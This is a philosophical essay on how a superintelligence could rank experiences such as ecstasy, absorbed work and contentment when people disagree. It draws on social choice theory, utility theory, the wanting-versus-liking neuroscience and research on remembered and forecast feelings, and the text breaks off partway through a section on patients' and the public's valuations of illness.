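# How a superintelligence could rank experiences when people disagree about which are better

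## What has to be ranked, and the case used throughout

Ranking experiences means saying which kinds of conscious experience are better than others. Philosophers have argued about this since Plato, who compared the life of pleasure with the life of thought in the *Philebus*. For most of that time the argument had few practical consequences, because nobody could create experiences on demand. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task, might be able to create enormous numbers of them, in existing people or in new minds that it builds. It would then need some ranking of experiences, or some way of acting without one. Two fields are relevant to this problem: moral philosophy, which studies what makes an experience good, and social choice theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes as the study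 of procedures for turning many people's votes, preferences or judgments into one collective result.

The second field is useful mainly because people disagree about which experiences are better, even when the choices are familiar. In 2020 Gallup asked adults in 116 countries and territories whether they would rather live a calm life or an exciting one. *The World Prefers a Calm Life to an Exciting Life* (Crabtree and Lai) reports that 72% chose calm and 16% chose excitement. Every region had a minority who did not choose calm. In East Asia 10% chose excitement, in Western Europe 24% did, and in South Asia 24% wanted both. Gallup reports that 64% of adults under 35 preferred calm, compared with 86% of those aged 50 and over. *Is Your Life in Balance?* (NYU School of Global Public Health, 2023) presents later data from more than 140 countries, in which more than 74% preferred calm.

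These answers are about whole lives, a less specific subject than single experiences, and Crabtree and Lai suspect that the pandemic made calm look more attractive than usual. The percentages also measure only how many people prefer each option, not how strongly they prefer it.

### Experiences, preferences and utilities

An *experience-state* is a kind of conscious experience, together with the brain state that produces it, considered as something that can be better or worse. Examples include absorption in a chess problem and mild seasickness. The definition includes the brain state because deliberately producing an experience requires acting on a brain, or on whatever does the same job in an artificial mind.

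*Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, and it is only one feature of an experience-state. For example, people with pain asymbolia, a condition mentioned in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, feel pain without finding it unpleasant.

A *preference* is somebody's comparative evaluation of two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "agent A prefers X to Y" and separates it from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. It is also easy to run preference together with choice. A sick man can prefer to be well when there is nothing he can do about it, an example of the economist Kenneth Arrow's that Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, use to make this point. Nor do people always prefer what has the higher valence. The Center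 on Long-Term Risk mentions people who would refuse to enter a machine that gave them bliss, and a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. (Which mental phenomena make a life go well, and how, is a matter on which the leading theories of well-being disagree, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* notes.)

An ordering alone does not show how far apart the options are, but choices involving gambles can. Suppose a woman prefers the opera to a film, and a film to an evening at home. We assign 1 to the opera and 0 to the evening at home. We then offer her a choice between the film for certain and a gamble that gives her the opera with some probability and the evening at home otherwise. She takes the gamble when the chance of the opera is 95%, and the film when it is 10%. At some probability in between, she does not care which she gets. If that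 probability is 70%, the film gets the number 0.7.

That number is a *utility*. Utilities represent one person's preferences, including those between gambles, and a 1940s theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the conditions under which they exist. abramdemski's *VNM Theorem* states that anyone whose preferences meet four assumptions prefers gambles as if maximising the average value of some utility function. Roughly, the assumptions are that the person can compare any two gambles, that their preferences never run in a circle, that for anything between their best and worst options some gamble on those two is exactly as good, and that mixing the same third gamble into both sides of a comparison does not reverse the preference.

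The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. The woman's 0, 0.7 and 1 could also be 20, 76 and 100, since a 70% chance of 100 and a 30% chance of 20 average out at 76. In general, if W is a correct set of utilities for her, so is aW + b for any positive a and any b. Economists once used "utility" to mean pleasure, but in the modern theory a person's utilities are numbers derived from her preferences. Whether differences in those numbers measure differences in how well off she is remains in dispute. Greaves and Lederman list Amartya Sen and John Weymark among those who have contested the idea, and John Broome among its defenders.

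Everything so far concerns one person at a time. Comparisons between people come in two forms, and which one a procedure needs matters a good deal.

A *level comparison* is a claim that one person is better off in one state than another person is in some state. Greaves and Lederman think it obvious, for example, that each of them is better off now than the average slave in ancient Rome was. A *unit comparison* is a claim that one person gains more from one change than another person gains from some change. In their example, a man who gives five dollars towards mosquito nets loses far less than the child who gets a net can expect to gain.

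Both claims sound like common sense, but preferences alone do not obviously support either. Greaves and Lederman imagine two people, Emily and Faruk, who each have their own preference ordering of all possible states of affairs. Nothing in the two orderings shows how a position in Emily's compares with a position in Faruk's. A hedonist, who thinks that well-being consists in pleasant experience, can make the comparison more easily by appealing to similarities between their brains.

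### What the superintelligence knows

Suppose the superintelligence can read any brain state in full detail, predict what any person would report about any experience, and produce any experience-state in as many minds as its resources allow. This generous assumption is close to one that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes in *Personal Universes* (2019). He divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into three parts: extracting each person's values, merging them, and building a system that acts on the result. He takes the first part as solved and regards the merging as the hardest of the three.

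None of these abilities includes a standard of "better". The AI learns what people feel, what they will report and what they want, and the claim that one experience is better than another is a further claim. A case from the Center on Long-Term Risk brings this out. Imagine an artificial mind in which the signal from the emotional centre has its sign flipped on the way to the motivational centre, so that the mind pursues whatever makes it suffer. An AI with a complete wiring diagram would know all about the flip. It could predict everything the mind will do, and how each moment will feel. It would still have to decide whether to go by what the mind pursues or by what it feels, and the wiring diagram does not contain the answer. (The essay's own inclination is to side mostly with the feelings.)

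Rationality does not supply the standard either. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes an advanced AI's goals as a utility function that assigns values to states of affairs. Under decision theory, an agent with such a function should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out that "value" here means value according to that agent. Two AIs can therefore both follow this rule perfectly even if one ranks ecstasy first and the other ranks it last.

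If there are objective facts about value, a superintelligence might discover them, but it would need more than brain scans to do so. The people whose preferences it overruled would also want to hear its reasons.

### When one ranking has to serve for everybody

Most disagreements about experience don't need to be resolved. If one person likes excitement and another likes calm, each can have what they like. A common ranking is necessary only when a single choice binds many people.

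Yampolskiy would avoid such choices almost entirely. He proposes that the AI give each person their own simulated universe, continuously adjusted to their values, so that it would not have to merge different people's values. People could visit one another's universes, and two or more could share one if they agreed on a common set of values, though it would fit each of them less well and they would need the option of a "divorce". If the technology worked, this would remove a large part of the conflict, probably most of it.

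Some disagreement would remain even if everyone had a private universe. Yampolskiy mentions that people with extreme preferences may want to stop others from living as they choose, and that somebody still has to allocate resources among the universes. The first problem seems to extend beyond extreme preferences. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a world with two inhabitants, Chris, who cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy, who cares only that nobody builds them. If each had a private universe, Chris could build his towers. Dorothy's universe could have no towers, and the AI could even make her believe that none exist anywhere, but she would not get what she wants because Chris would still be building them. Similarly, people with ordinary moral concerns, such as reducing poverty or cruelty, want the world to change, and a convincing simulation of the change would not give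 them what they want.

Creating new minds is an even harder problem for private universes, because a mind that does not exist yet has no favourite state. Its preferences will depend on how the AI builds it, and an AI could presumably build minds that approve of whatever state they are in. If ecstatic and contented minds would each endorse their own state, asking them afterwards would not help to choose between the two, so somebody has to decide for all of them beforehand.

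### The running case

Suppose an AI is about to create a very large number of new minds, all with the same kind of experience, and must choose from three kinds. *Ecstasy* (E) is overwhelming pleasure that leaves room for little else. *Absorbed work* (A) is complete concentration on a difficult task, with some strain. *Quiet contentment* (C) is calm, mild and undemanding. For now, the case leaves aside the option of dividing the resources among the three.

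The AI consults nine people, who fall into three groups. Their utilities are as follows, with each person's worst state at 0 and best at 1.

| Group | Ecstasy (E) | Absorbed work (A) | Quiet contentment (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Three people | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Two people | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |

The 0.1 in the first row comes from a gamble, exactly as the film's 0.7 did. Those four people are indifferent between contentment for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of ecstasy and a 90% chance of absorbed work:

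0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

They would take the gamble if the chance of ecstasy were 11%, but would choose contentment if it were 9%. For them, contentment is only a little better than absorbed work, compared with how much better ecstasy is. The three people in the second row would give up certain contentment for more than a 20% chance of absorbed work, with ecstasy as the other outcome. The last two people place absorbed work nearly halfway between ecstasy and contentment. They would give up certain absorbed work only for more than a 45% chance of contentment, again with ecstasy as the alternative.

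A 0 in the table marks the state a person ranks last, so someone could think all three states wonderful and still have a 0 in his row. Similarly, the 0.1 does not mean that the four find contentment a tenth as pleasant as ecstasy.

The rows also don't share a scale. If we multiply the last two people's numbers by ten, contentment stands at 10 and absorbed work at 4.5, but all their preferences stay the same, including those between gambles. Yet their gain from getting contentment instead of ecstasy now looks ten times as large compared with anyone else's. Running every row from 0 to 1 is one normalisation, a rule for setting each person's zero and unit so that the numbers can be added. Like any other normalisation, it needs a defence.

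Each of the three states the AI could produce comes first under at least one procedure that people use or seriously defend. Many more procedures are possible. An *aggregation rule* turns many people's preferences into one ranking. Nine voters choosing between two options can divide in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and for each of these a rule can pick the first option, the second or a tie. That makes 3⁵¹² possible rules, a number with 245 digits. Nearly all of them are silly, but ruling those out requires further conditions, and people disagree about the conditions too.

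The argument goes back at least to eighteenth-century France. Nicolas de Condorcet wanted to compare options two at a time by majority vote, while his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda defended a count of points. Condorcet also found the best-known problem with his own method, which is that majority preferences can form a circle. Suppose a third of a group ranks the states E, A, C; another third ranks them A, C, E; and the last third ranks them C, E, A. Then two thirds prefer ecstasy to absorbed work, two thirds prefer absorbed work to contentment, and two thirds prefer contentment to ecstasy. The nine people in the table produce no such circle, but the winner still depends on the procedure.

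## Deciding what each preference is about

In the running case, each of the nine people gave numbers for ecstasy, absorbed work and contentment. The numbers don't show what each person had in mind, so an AI should check that they were all answering the same question before it combines their answers.

### Four things "I prefer X to Y" can mean

Someone who says "I prefer contentment to ecstasy" may want contentment for herself or for people in general. She may be predicting that contentment feels better, or she may judge it more worthwhile regardless of how it feels.

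One person can answer differently in each sense. The fasting monk, for example, presumably expects that dinner would feel better. He judges the fast more worthwhile and wants it for himself, but he may not want his neighbours to go hungry. If he says "I prefer fasting" and a neighbour says "I prefer dinner", they may still agree about which feels better, which is more admirable, and who should fast and who should eat.

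Many disagreements are like this and disappear once people say what they mean. Gallup asked people about their own lives, so someone who chose calm was not contradicting someone who chose excitement.

It is easy to mistake a prediction about what someone will enjoy for a want. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on hedonism and preferences, Brian Tomasik describes a boy who wants to become a palaeontologist but grows up to find other careers more rewarding. Tomasik doubts that the man betrays the boy by taking another job. The boy was mostly predicting what he would enjoy, and his underlying wish to do what makes him happy stayed the same. Two people who make opposite predictions about how the same person will feel contradict each other, but that person's experience can show who is right.

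Preferences about other people are harder to reconcile. Chris and Dorothy could explain themselves perfectly and still disagree over the domino towers. Preferences like theirs can also go unmet without the person who holds them knowing. Tomasik gives the example of a friend who leaves a diary marked private on the shelf while she takes a shower. If her preference is about the diary and not her own peace of mind, a guest who reads it thwarts that preference even if she never finds out.

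If an AI counts what people want for others as well as for themselves, someone loved by many people gets counted many times. Tomasik finds this double counting odd, but he wonders whether it seems odd only because most of us care mainly about ourselves.

In the running example, every preference has to be about others, because the new minds do not exist yet. Suppose the AI asks the nine people which state the new minds should have, and the rows of the table are their answers. It should then ask for their reasons. One of the four who chose ecstasy may have done so because she thinks it feels best. If she is wrong, the AI can correct her, and she may change her answer. Someone who chose absorbed work because he thinks it is more worthwhile could accept every fact about how the three states feel and still choose it.

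### Three accounts of what makes an experience good

Suppose two people have cleared up all of this and still disagree about the same new minds. One thinks ecstasy is the better experience, and the other thinks contentment is. Whether one of them must be wrong depends on what makes an experience good.

Hewitt (2008), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, argues that goodness is something we feel. On her view all pleasant experiences share one felt quality, which is goodness itself, and all unpleasant ones share the opposite quality, badness. We get the concept of goodness from feeling it. (She now writes as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, and in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* she calls the position "analytic hedonism".)

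Her main example is pain, which normally combines a sensation, such as burning or stabbing, with unpleasantness. Opiates can separate the two. Patients on morphine often report that the pain is still there but they no longer care about it.

Critics take this as evidence that the badness lies in our reaction to the sensation. The philosopher Sharon Street poses a dilemma for realists. If a sensation can be pain without anyone minding it, a realist has to call it bad even for a person who enjoys it. If minding it is part of what makes it pain, its badness depends on our attitudes after all. Hewitt replies that the minding is itself a feeling. The burning sensation alone is not bad, but the unpleasantness that usually comes with it is bad without any further reaction from us.

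The philosopher Alan Fuchs doubted that all pleasures share one quality, because he found nothing in common between the sound of a rock band and the taste of a great wine. Hewitt answers with experiments by Michel Cabanac, who asked people to rate the pleasantness of various combinations, such as sweetness with sourness or cold with fatigue, and then let them adjust one of the two as they liked. They tended to choose the level at which their own ratings gave the highest total. The pattern held when he paired cold with a video game, and pain with money. Each person therefore seems to have a single scale for very different pleasures. Hewitt admits that this does not prove that the scale is a felt quality, which she thinks only introspection can establish. The experiments also don't show whether one person's scale matches another's.

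If Hewitt is right, at least one side in our disagreement is mistaken. Each state contains some amount of felt goodness, whatever anyone thinks of it, and the better state contains more. A person who ranks absorbed work first because it is more worthwhile would also be mistaken, unless the work led to good feelings elsewhere. Hewitt explains such errors by saying that we feel good when we think about a thing and then attribute the goodness to the thing itself.

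On the second account, an experience is good because the person who has it likes it. Richard Hall, one of the opponents Hewitt discusses, holds that a pain is unpleasant because we dislike it, and that the dislike is a separate mental state from the sensation. The same sensation can then be good for one person and bad for another. It can also go from bad to good for one person, as when we come to enjoy a food that once disgusted us.

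Suppose Ana says that olives taste good, Ben says that they don't, and neither seems to be mistaken. Philosophers call this *faultless disagreement*, and they argue about whether it is possible. If Ana only means "good to me", she and Ben don't disagree, but if they are talking about a fact about olives, one of them is wrong. Some philosophers reply that the truth of "olives taste good" varies with the taster. Others say that the disagreement is about what to do. Ana and Ben can have that kind of disagreement even if both are right about their own tastes, for example when they have to decide what goes on a shared pizza.

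On the third account, the better experience for a person is the one they prefer. Tomasik defends this by appeal to the Golden Rule. He wants his own preferences satisfied, even when that wouldn't make him happier, so he should go by other people's preferences too. The monk and his neighbour can agree that dinner feels better, make opposite choices, and both be right about what is better for them.

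This account has to specify which preferences count, and that is difficult. Most of our preferences are dormant, such as Tomasik's example of the preference not to be held upside down by an elephant's trunk. He also imagines a pig that wants above all to be tortured, and wants it even more during the torture, despite being in agony. The usual response is to count idealised preferences, meaning what the pig or person would prefer with full information and no errors of reasoning. But there is more than one way to idealise a preference, and Tomasik concedes that the results may differ significantly.

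If liking or preference makes an experience good, then the new minds' own liking or preference is what matters for them. The nine people can predict what the new minds will like or prefer, but the nine people's tastes don't determine it.

### Whether two people in the same state can disagree about it

A tempting argument would reduce the disagreement further. An experience-state includes the brain state that produces it, and liking is something that brains do, so two people in exactly the same experience-state must like it equally. Ana and Ben were never in the same state, because only the signals from their tongues matched. Any remaining conflict must therefore be between people judging a state from outside.

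How much this argument proves depends on how much of the brain counts as part of the state. If only the sensory part counts, the argument fails, because Ana and Ben share the sensation but differ in how much they like it. If the whole brain counts, the argument succeeds but is nearly useless, because no two people have ever had identical brains, and two people who did would presumably agree about most other things as well. In the useful version, the state includes the sensation and whatever makes it pleasant, while memories, beliefs and values can vary.

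That version requires the pleasantness to stay fixed while the rest of the mind changes. Austen Clark, another of Hewitt's opponents, would object that the same sensation may hurt less when the person has different preferences. The AI could respond by including those preferences in the state, but each addition brings the state closer to including the whole brain.

The argument is still useful because it forces the AI to specify what it intends to build. "Absorbed work, with some strain" could describe a mind that relishes the strain or one that puts up with it. The three people who rank absorbed work first may be picturing the first kind of mind, and the four who rank it last may be picturing the second. If so, part of their disagreement will disappear when the AI specifies which kind it means.

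A simpler reason to think outside judgements are unavoidable is that a ranking compares two states, and nobody is in both at once. Someone in ecstasy can only compare it with a memory or an idea of contentment, if she can compare them at all.

Judgements made from outside an experience may still matter. A person who values absorbed work because it gets something done is ranking it by its results, not ranking brain states. If an AI ignored her view because she isn't in the state being judged, it would be assuming that only how an experience feels from the inside matters, which she denies.

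### Wanting without liking

If people always liked what they wanted, it would matter less whether the AI went by liking or by preference. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Kent Berridge recalls that he and his colleagues believed liking and wanting went together until the late 1980s, when their experiments on rats changed their minds.

The first problem was how to measure liking in an animal that can't report it. The amount a rat eats is a poor guide, because it depends on the rat's motivation as well as on how good the food tastes. Berridge's group looked at facial reactions instead. Babies, apes and rats all make characteristic movements, such as licking their lips, in response to sweet tastes, and they gape at bitter ones. The experimenter puts the liquid straight into the rat's mouth. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles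 in eating and hunger* explains that the rat therefore doesn't have to approach or choose the food.

Most neuroscientists once thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system, produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that turned them against this idea. The researchers used a toxin to remove 98–99% of the dopamine from two reward areas in rats' brains. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward voluntarily, but they showed normal facial signs of liking when a sweet solution reached their mouths. They could also learn to find a sweet taste disgusting, and their facial reactions changed to match. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder but did not make them like it more. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews further studies with the same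 pattern, including one in which animals with extra dopamine receptors of one type became less willing to work for a reward but kept their liking reactions.

There is also evidence from people. Robinson and Berridge report that Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them. In another study, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low to feel or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless, and many insisted that they were pressing the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

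Robinson and Berridge put this kind of "wanting" in quotation marks to mean a pull towards rewards that is often triggered by cues and sometimes unconscious. It can persist in people who sincerely want to quit.

"Wanting" can even attach to something painful. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made rats seek out a metal rod that shocked them, and Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, identified a type of neuron whose activation is enough to produce this effect. They made neurons in the central amygdala sensitive to light, and a laser switched these on whenever a rat came within two centimetres of the rod. Control rats received an average of 1.75 shocks a day over three days, kicked bedding at the rod and then avoided it. Rats with the effective stimulation received about 14 a day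 and climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. When the experimenters turned the laser off, contacts fell to less than a quarter of the earlier level.

Pain relief from the laser doesn't explain the rats' behavior well, because they often still flinched. Nor does the laser itself being the reward. The rats could have had the laser without the shock by sitting beside the rod, but none did, and a dummy rod that came with the laser and gave no shock attracted them no more than it attracted the controls. Nguyen and Berridge add that the rats may have "wanted" the rod and not the shocks, which could have stayed as unpleasant as ever.

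Edmund Rolls disputes that wanting and liking are separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents his theory that a single specification of a goal in the brain accounts for both the effort to get a reward and the pleasure of getting it. On this theory, wanting and liking only appear to dissociate, and what Berridge calls "wanting" is a form of conditioned approach. The theory would explain why wanting and liking usually go together, but it is harder to reconcile with a rat that shows every sign of enjoying sugar and makes no effort to get any.

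A more basic worry is that faces can mislead. Hewitt cites a patient who smiled and laughed when a doctor stimulated a supposed pleasure region of her brain, but who one day said angrily that she did not enjoy it at all. The patients' ratings of milkshakes matter because they don't depend on reading faces. Both shock-rod studies come from Berridge's own group. They also used artificial stimulation, so they show that wanting and liking can separate dramatically, but not how often this happens in ordinary life.

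Even so, an AI should not infer that a mind enjoys ecstasy just because it keeps pressing a button to get it. Tomasik agrees that liking should take priority over wanting when they conflict. He thinks preference utilitarians can usually agree, because people who want something without liking it tend to wish they didn't want it, as many addicts do. If someone wants a thing, doesn't like it, and doesn't object to wanting it, Tomasik faces the same problem as in the pig case.

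### Counting the parts of a brain

Tomasik deals with the pig by treating it as many voters instead of one. A brain contains many subsystems that push for different actions. Late at night, some push for sleep and others for staying up to reply to a comment, and the stronger coalition decides what the person does. If replying wins by 55% to 45%, the net preference for it is only 10 points. Pulling a hand out of scalding water wins by a much larger margin, and many more neurons cast strong votes, so that preference counts for far more.

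In ordinary cases this changes little. The AI gets the same 10 points whether it counts both sides or takes the person's decision along with its margin. The results differ when the decision does not reflect the votes, as in the artificial mind with the flipped signal. Tomasik calls this a "rigged election" and would count what the voters felt. His approach mixes hedonism and preference utilitarianism, since most of the voters he has in mind are the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and suffering.

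The obvious objection is that this overrides what people say they want. Suppose your neurons would, on the whole, accept a kick in the knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, but you refuse. Tomasik's intuition is that nobody should kick you, because it would violate your liberty, though he feels some pity for the neurons that miss the rides. If you wanted the deal but your neurons would suffer more from the kick than they enjoyed the park, he would be more inclined to forbid it. So he doesn't simply add up the preferences, and he seems to give extra weight to avoiding the kick, whether you or your neurons object to it.

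He also gives practical reasons for leaving people alone. Our guesses about what their neurons want could easily be less accurate than their own introspection. Even if our guesses were better, people would resent this kind of control, and authoritarian leaders could abuse it. He would therefore err on the side of personal freedom in most cases, perhaps with nudges that leave every option open.

The point about accuracy hardly applies to a superintelligence that can read every brain state, but resentment is still a problem, and so is the risk of abuse if a person controls the AI. Even if the AI could avoid both, it would still have to decide whether your refusal matters in its own right.

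Tomasik allows that a subsystem which overrides pleasure may be a genuine voter or may be committing "voter fraud", depending on the case. If the monk's sense of vocation is a genuine voter when it overrules his hunger, the AI should let him fast, but if it is committing fraud, the AI should feed him. We can't tell which it is from his neurons. Subtracting 45 from 55 also assumes that the votes of different subsystems come in the same unit. This is the problem of comparing units between people, but within one person.

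## Collecting reports of experience and checking them

To find out whether ecstasy feels better than absorbed work or contentment, an AI would have to start with people's reports of their experiences. Some people might lie to get the result they want, but honest people make mistakes too, and psychologists have studied these mistakes for decades.

### Ways of asking

The most direct method is to ask people how they feel during an experience. Researchers send prompts to people's phones at random times or give them a dial to turn as their feelings change. Each rating covers a single moment, so judging a whole episode requires combining several ratings. Suppose a woman rates her discomfort from 0 to 10 every five minutes. Her ratings are 2, 5 and 8 in one episode, and 2, 5, 8 and 4 in a longer one. If every point counts the same, the totals are 15 and 19. The longer episode is worse because it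 contains everything in the shorter one plus five more unpleasant minutes.

People who judge an episode as a whole don't seem to add it up like this. The two series come from an experiment in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues. Participants read ratings that somebody else had supposedly given during something unpleasant, such as loud drilling, and thought the longer series was much less bad. The average of the worst and last ratings predicts this, since it is (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 for the shorter series and (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 for the longer one. Psychologists call this the *peak-end rule*.

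Asking people to rate an experience from memory ("How bad was it overall?") therefore measures the impression it left on them, which is different from what asking during the experience measures.

Researchers can also let people try two experiences and then ask which one they would repeat. One advantage is that people have to repeat the experience they choose, but their choices only rank the two experiences. If 22 out of 32 people would rather repeat the second experience, 69% prefer it, but we don't know how much better they think it is.

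The gambles in the running case, which economists call *standard gambles*, do show how much better people think one state is than another. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, explains that the answers measure well-being only if people choose gambles to maximise their expected well-being. Suppose they do, and someone is indifferent between the middle state and a gamble that gives the best state with probability p and the worst state otherwise. That person thinks the step from the middle state to the best is (1 − p) / p times as large as the step from the worst to the middle. For the four people who put contentment at 0.1, moving from contentment to ecstasy would be 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as big an improvement as moving from absorbed work to contentment.

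That assumption is questionable, because someone who dislikes risk will insist on a higher p, which makes the middle state look better than she thinks it is.

Health economists often use standard gambles with full health as the best outcome and death as the worst. They also use the *time trade-off*, which avoids gambling. A person says how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in some worse state. If the answer is seven, the state gets a value of 7 / 10 = 0.7. This method has its own bias, because people who care less about the distant future are more willing to give up the last few years, so their answers give the state too low a value.

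Both methods measure what people prefer, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how a state feels, especially when they come from people who have never been in it.

### Memories of pain

Kahneman and colleagues tested whether people would choose more pain over less for themselves. They asked 32 male students to hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. Some did the short trial first and others the long one. The students expected a third trial and had to choose which of the first two to repeat.

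Twenty-two of them chose the long trial. None would have if they had been trying to minimise their pain. In a repeat of the experiment, 24 out of 37 people made the same choice, which brought the total to 46 out of 69, or two thirds.

In the first experiment the students also used a dial to record their discomfort, from 0 to 14. Their discomfort was about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, and it fell by an average of 2.65 points while the water warmed in the long trial. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, as did five of the other 11. The peak-end rule predicts this, since the long trial had a better ending only for people who noticed the warming.

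Seventeen of the students, a majority, correctly said that the long trial had lasted longer, but knowing this had little effect on their choice. One muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

Kahneman and colleagues conclude that the students made a mistake. Someone could defend the choice by saying that a pleasant memory is worth some extra pain, but the researchers don't think that was the students' reason. Nobody mentioned any advantage of the long trial, and the researchers doubt that the students would have kept their hands in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds. Shadmehr (2013) describes a similar result for physical effort, in which people preferred pushing for longer if the force faded gradually.

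Medical patients remember pain in much the same way. In a 1996 study, Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier recorded the pain of 154 people during a colonoscopy and 133 people during lithotripsy, a treatment that breaks up kidney stones. The patients' later judgements of their total pain correlated with the pain at its worst moment and during the last three minutes. Long procedures did not leave noticeably worse memories than short ones, although colonoscopies in an earlier study had lasted from 4 to 69 minutes.

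In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tried to improve patients' memories of the procedure. They randomly assigned 682 patients to a normal colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument still for up to three minutes before removing it. The extra time was uncomfortable but not very painful. Patients in the second group rated their pain during the last part of the procedure at 1.7 out of 10, compared with 2.5 in the first group. Afterwards, they rated the whole procedure as slightly less unpleasant, at 4.4 compared with 4.9.

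The study's evidence for choosing more pain is weaker than it first appears. The extended procedures were less than a minute longer on average, and those patients also reported slightly less pain earlier on, probably by chance. Multiplying average pain by average duration gives about 99 for the normal group (3.7 × 26.8) and 97 for the extended group (3.5 × 27.6), so the extended group may have remembered less pain partly because they had slightly less. The trial mainly tested whether more patients would return for another colonoscopy, and the difference, 53% compared with 48%, was not statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for patients' medical histories and reasons for having the procedure.

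The trial also raises a question about the peak-end rule, because patients' average pain during the procedure predicted their memories better (a correlation of 0.56) than either their worst pain (0.44) or their final pain (0.33) did alone. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from many studies and found that the peak-end rule predicted people's overall judgements well (a correlation of 0.58), but that the simple average did about equally well. The length of the experience made almost no difference.

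So the neglect of duration is better established than the special importance of peaks and endings. Even the original pair of series fits either explanation, because someone who averaged all the moments would also prefer the longer series. The average of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, and adding a 4 lowers it to 4.75.

Earlier experiments described by Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026) in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation* give some evidence about how people form these judgements. People watched a sequence of amounts of money and then said what it was worth. Few relied only on the amounts they could recall. Most kept something like a running average, or combined one with what they remembered. People may not judge pains the same way, because amounts of money are much easier to average.

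The peak-end rule also has limits. According to *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, one study found that the rule became less accurate somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, when people relied more on general knowledge of what such events are like. Another study found that people judged whole days mostly by their average feeling, weighted by time, and largely ignored how the day ended.

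The neglect of duration is the bigger problem for the AI, because the new minds might be in their state for years. Quiet contentment is mild but can last for hours, while ecstasy is intense but brief for most people who have known it. If the nine people rely on memory, they will probably remember how intense each state was much better than how long it lasted.

### Forecasts of feeling

People who have never been in a state have to imagine what it is like. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies in which people overestimated how long they would feel bad after something unpleasant, including the end of a relationship, a lost election and a rejection by an employer. The researchers argue that people make this mistake because they don't foresee that they will recover by reinterpreting what has happened to them.

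Other psychologists suspected that part of the error came from the questions. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that people often predict quite accurately how strongly they will feel about an event, but that researchers ask them how they will feel in general. People take this question to be about the event. When researchers later ask how they feel, they are also thinking about other things, such as their lunch or their work.

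Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the critics had left out many contrary studies and misclassified others. Both sides agree that people overestimate how long their feelings last, so the dispute is mainly about intensity. Later work partly supports each side. *Using emotion to guide decisions* found that people making real decisions, such as which medical residency to apply for, predicted the intensity of their feelings better than their frequency or duration. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* notes that studies have found overestimates, underestimates and accurate forecasts, so it is too simple to say that people generally exaggerate.

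*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts, memories and momentary feelings in the same 209 people in Australia. Participants predicted how they would feel over the next week, then rated their feelings up to nine times a day during that week. Each evening they also rated how they remembered feeling and predicted how they would feel the next day. At the end of the week they again rated how they remembered feeling. The average scores, out of 100, were as follows.

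| Feelings | Forecast | Remembered | In the moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, whole week | 39.7 | 31.6 | 23.7 |
| Negative, single days | 29.5 | 29.5 | 23.7 |
| Positive, whole week | 46.7 | 48.9 | 43.4 |
| Positive, single days | 46.6 | 44.6 | 43.4 |

The second row is the most useful for checking forecasts. People's predictions of their negative feelings for the next day matched their memories of that day almost exactly, but the momentary ratings were about six points lower than both. Without the momentary ratings, we would conclude that the forecasts were accurate.

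The momentary ratings may also be biased. People answered about 71% of the prompts, and if they tended to ignore their phones when they were upset, the average for negative feelings would be too low. But *Accuracy of retrospective pain measurement in patients with chronic pain* found a gap in the same direction, with patients recalling more pain over the past seven days than they had recorded day by day.

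Participants in the Australian study still knew something about their future feelings, since those who predicted a worse day than usual tended to have one. This matters more for a ranking than the exact scores, because people can exaggerate all their feelings and still put them in the right order.

### Patients and the public

Illness is a much-studied case because some people are ill and others have to imagine it. In 1978 David Sackett and George Torrance used the time trade-off to ask people how they valued life on dialysis. Members of the public gave it about 0.39, and dialysis patients gave it about 0.56. Faced with ten years on dialysis, the public would give up about 6.1 of those years to be healthy, and patients would give up about 4.4.

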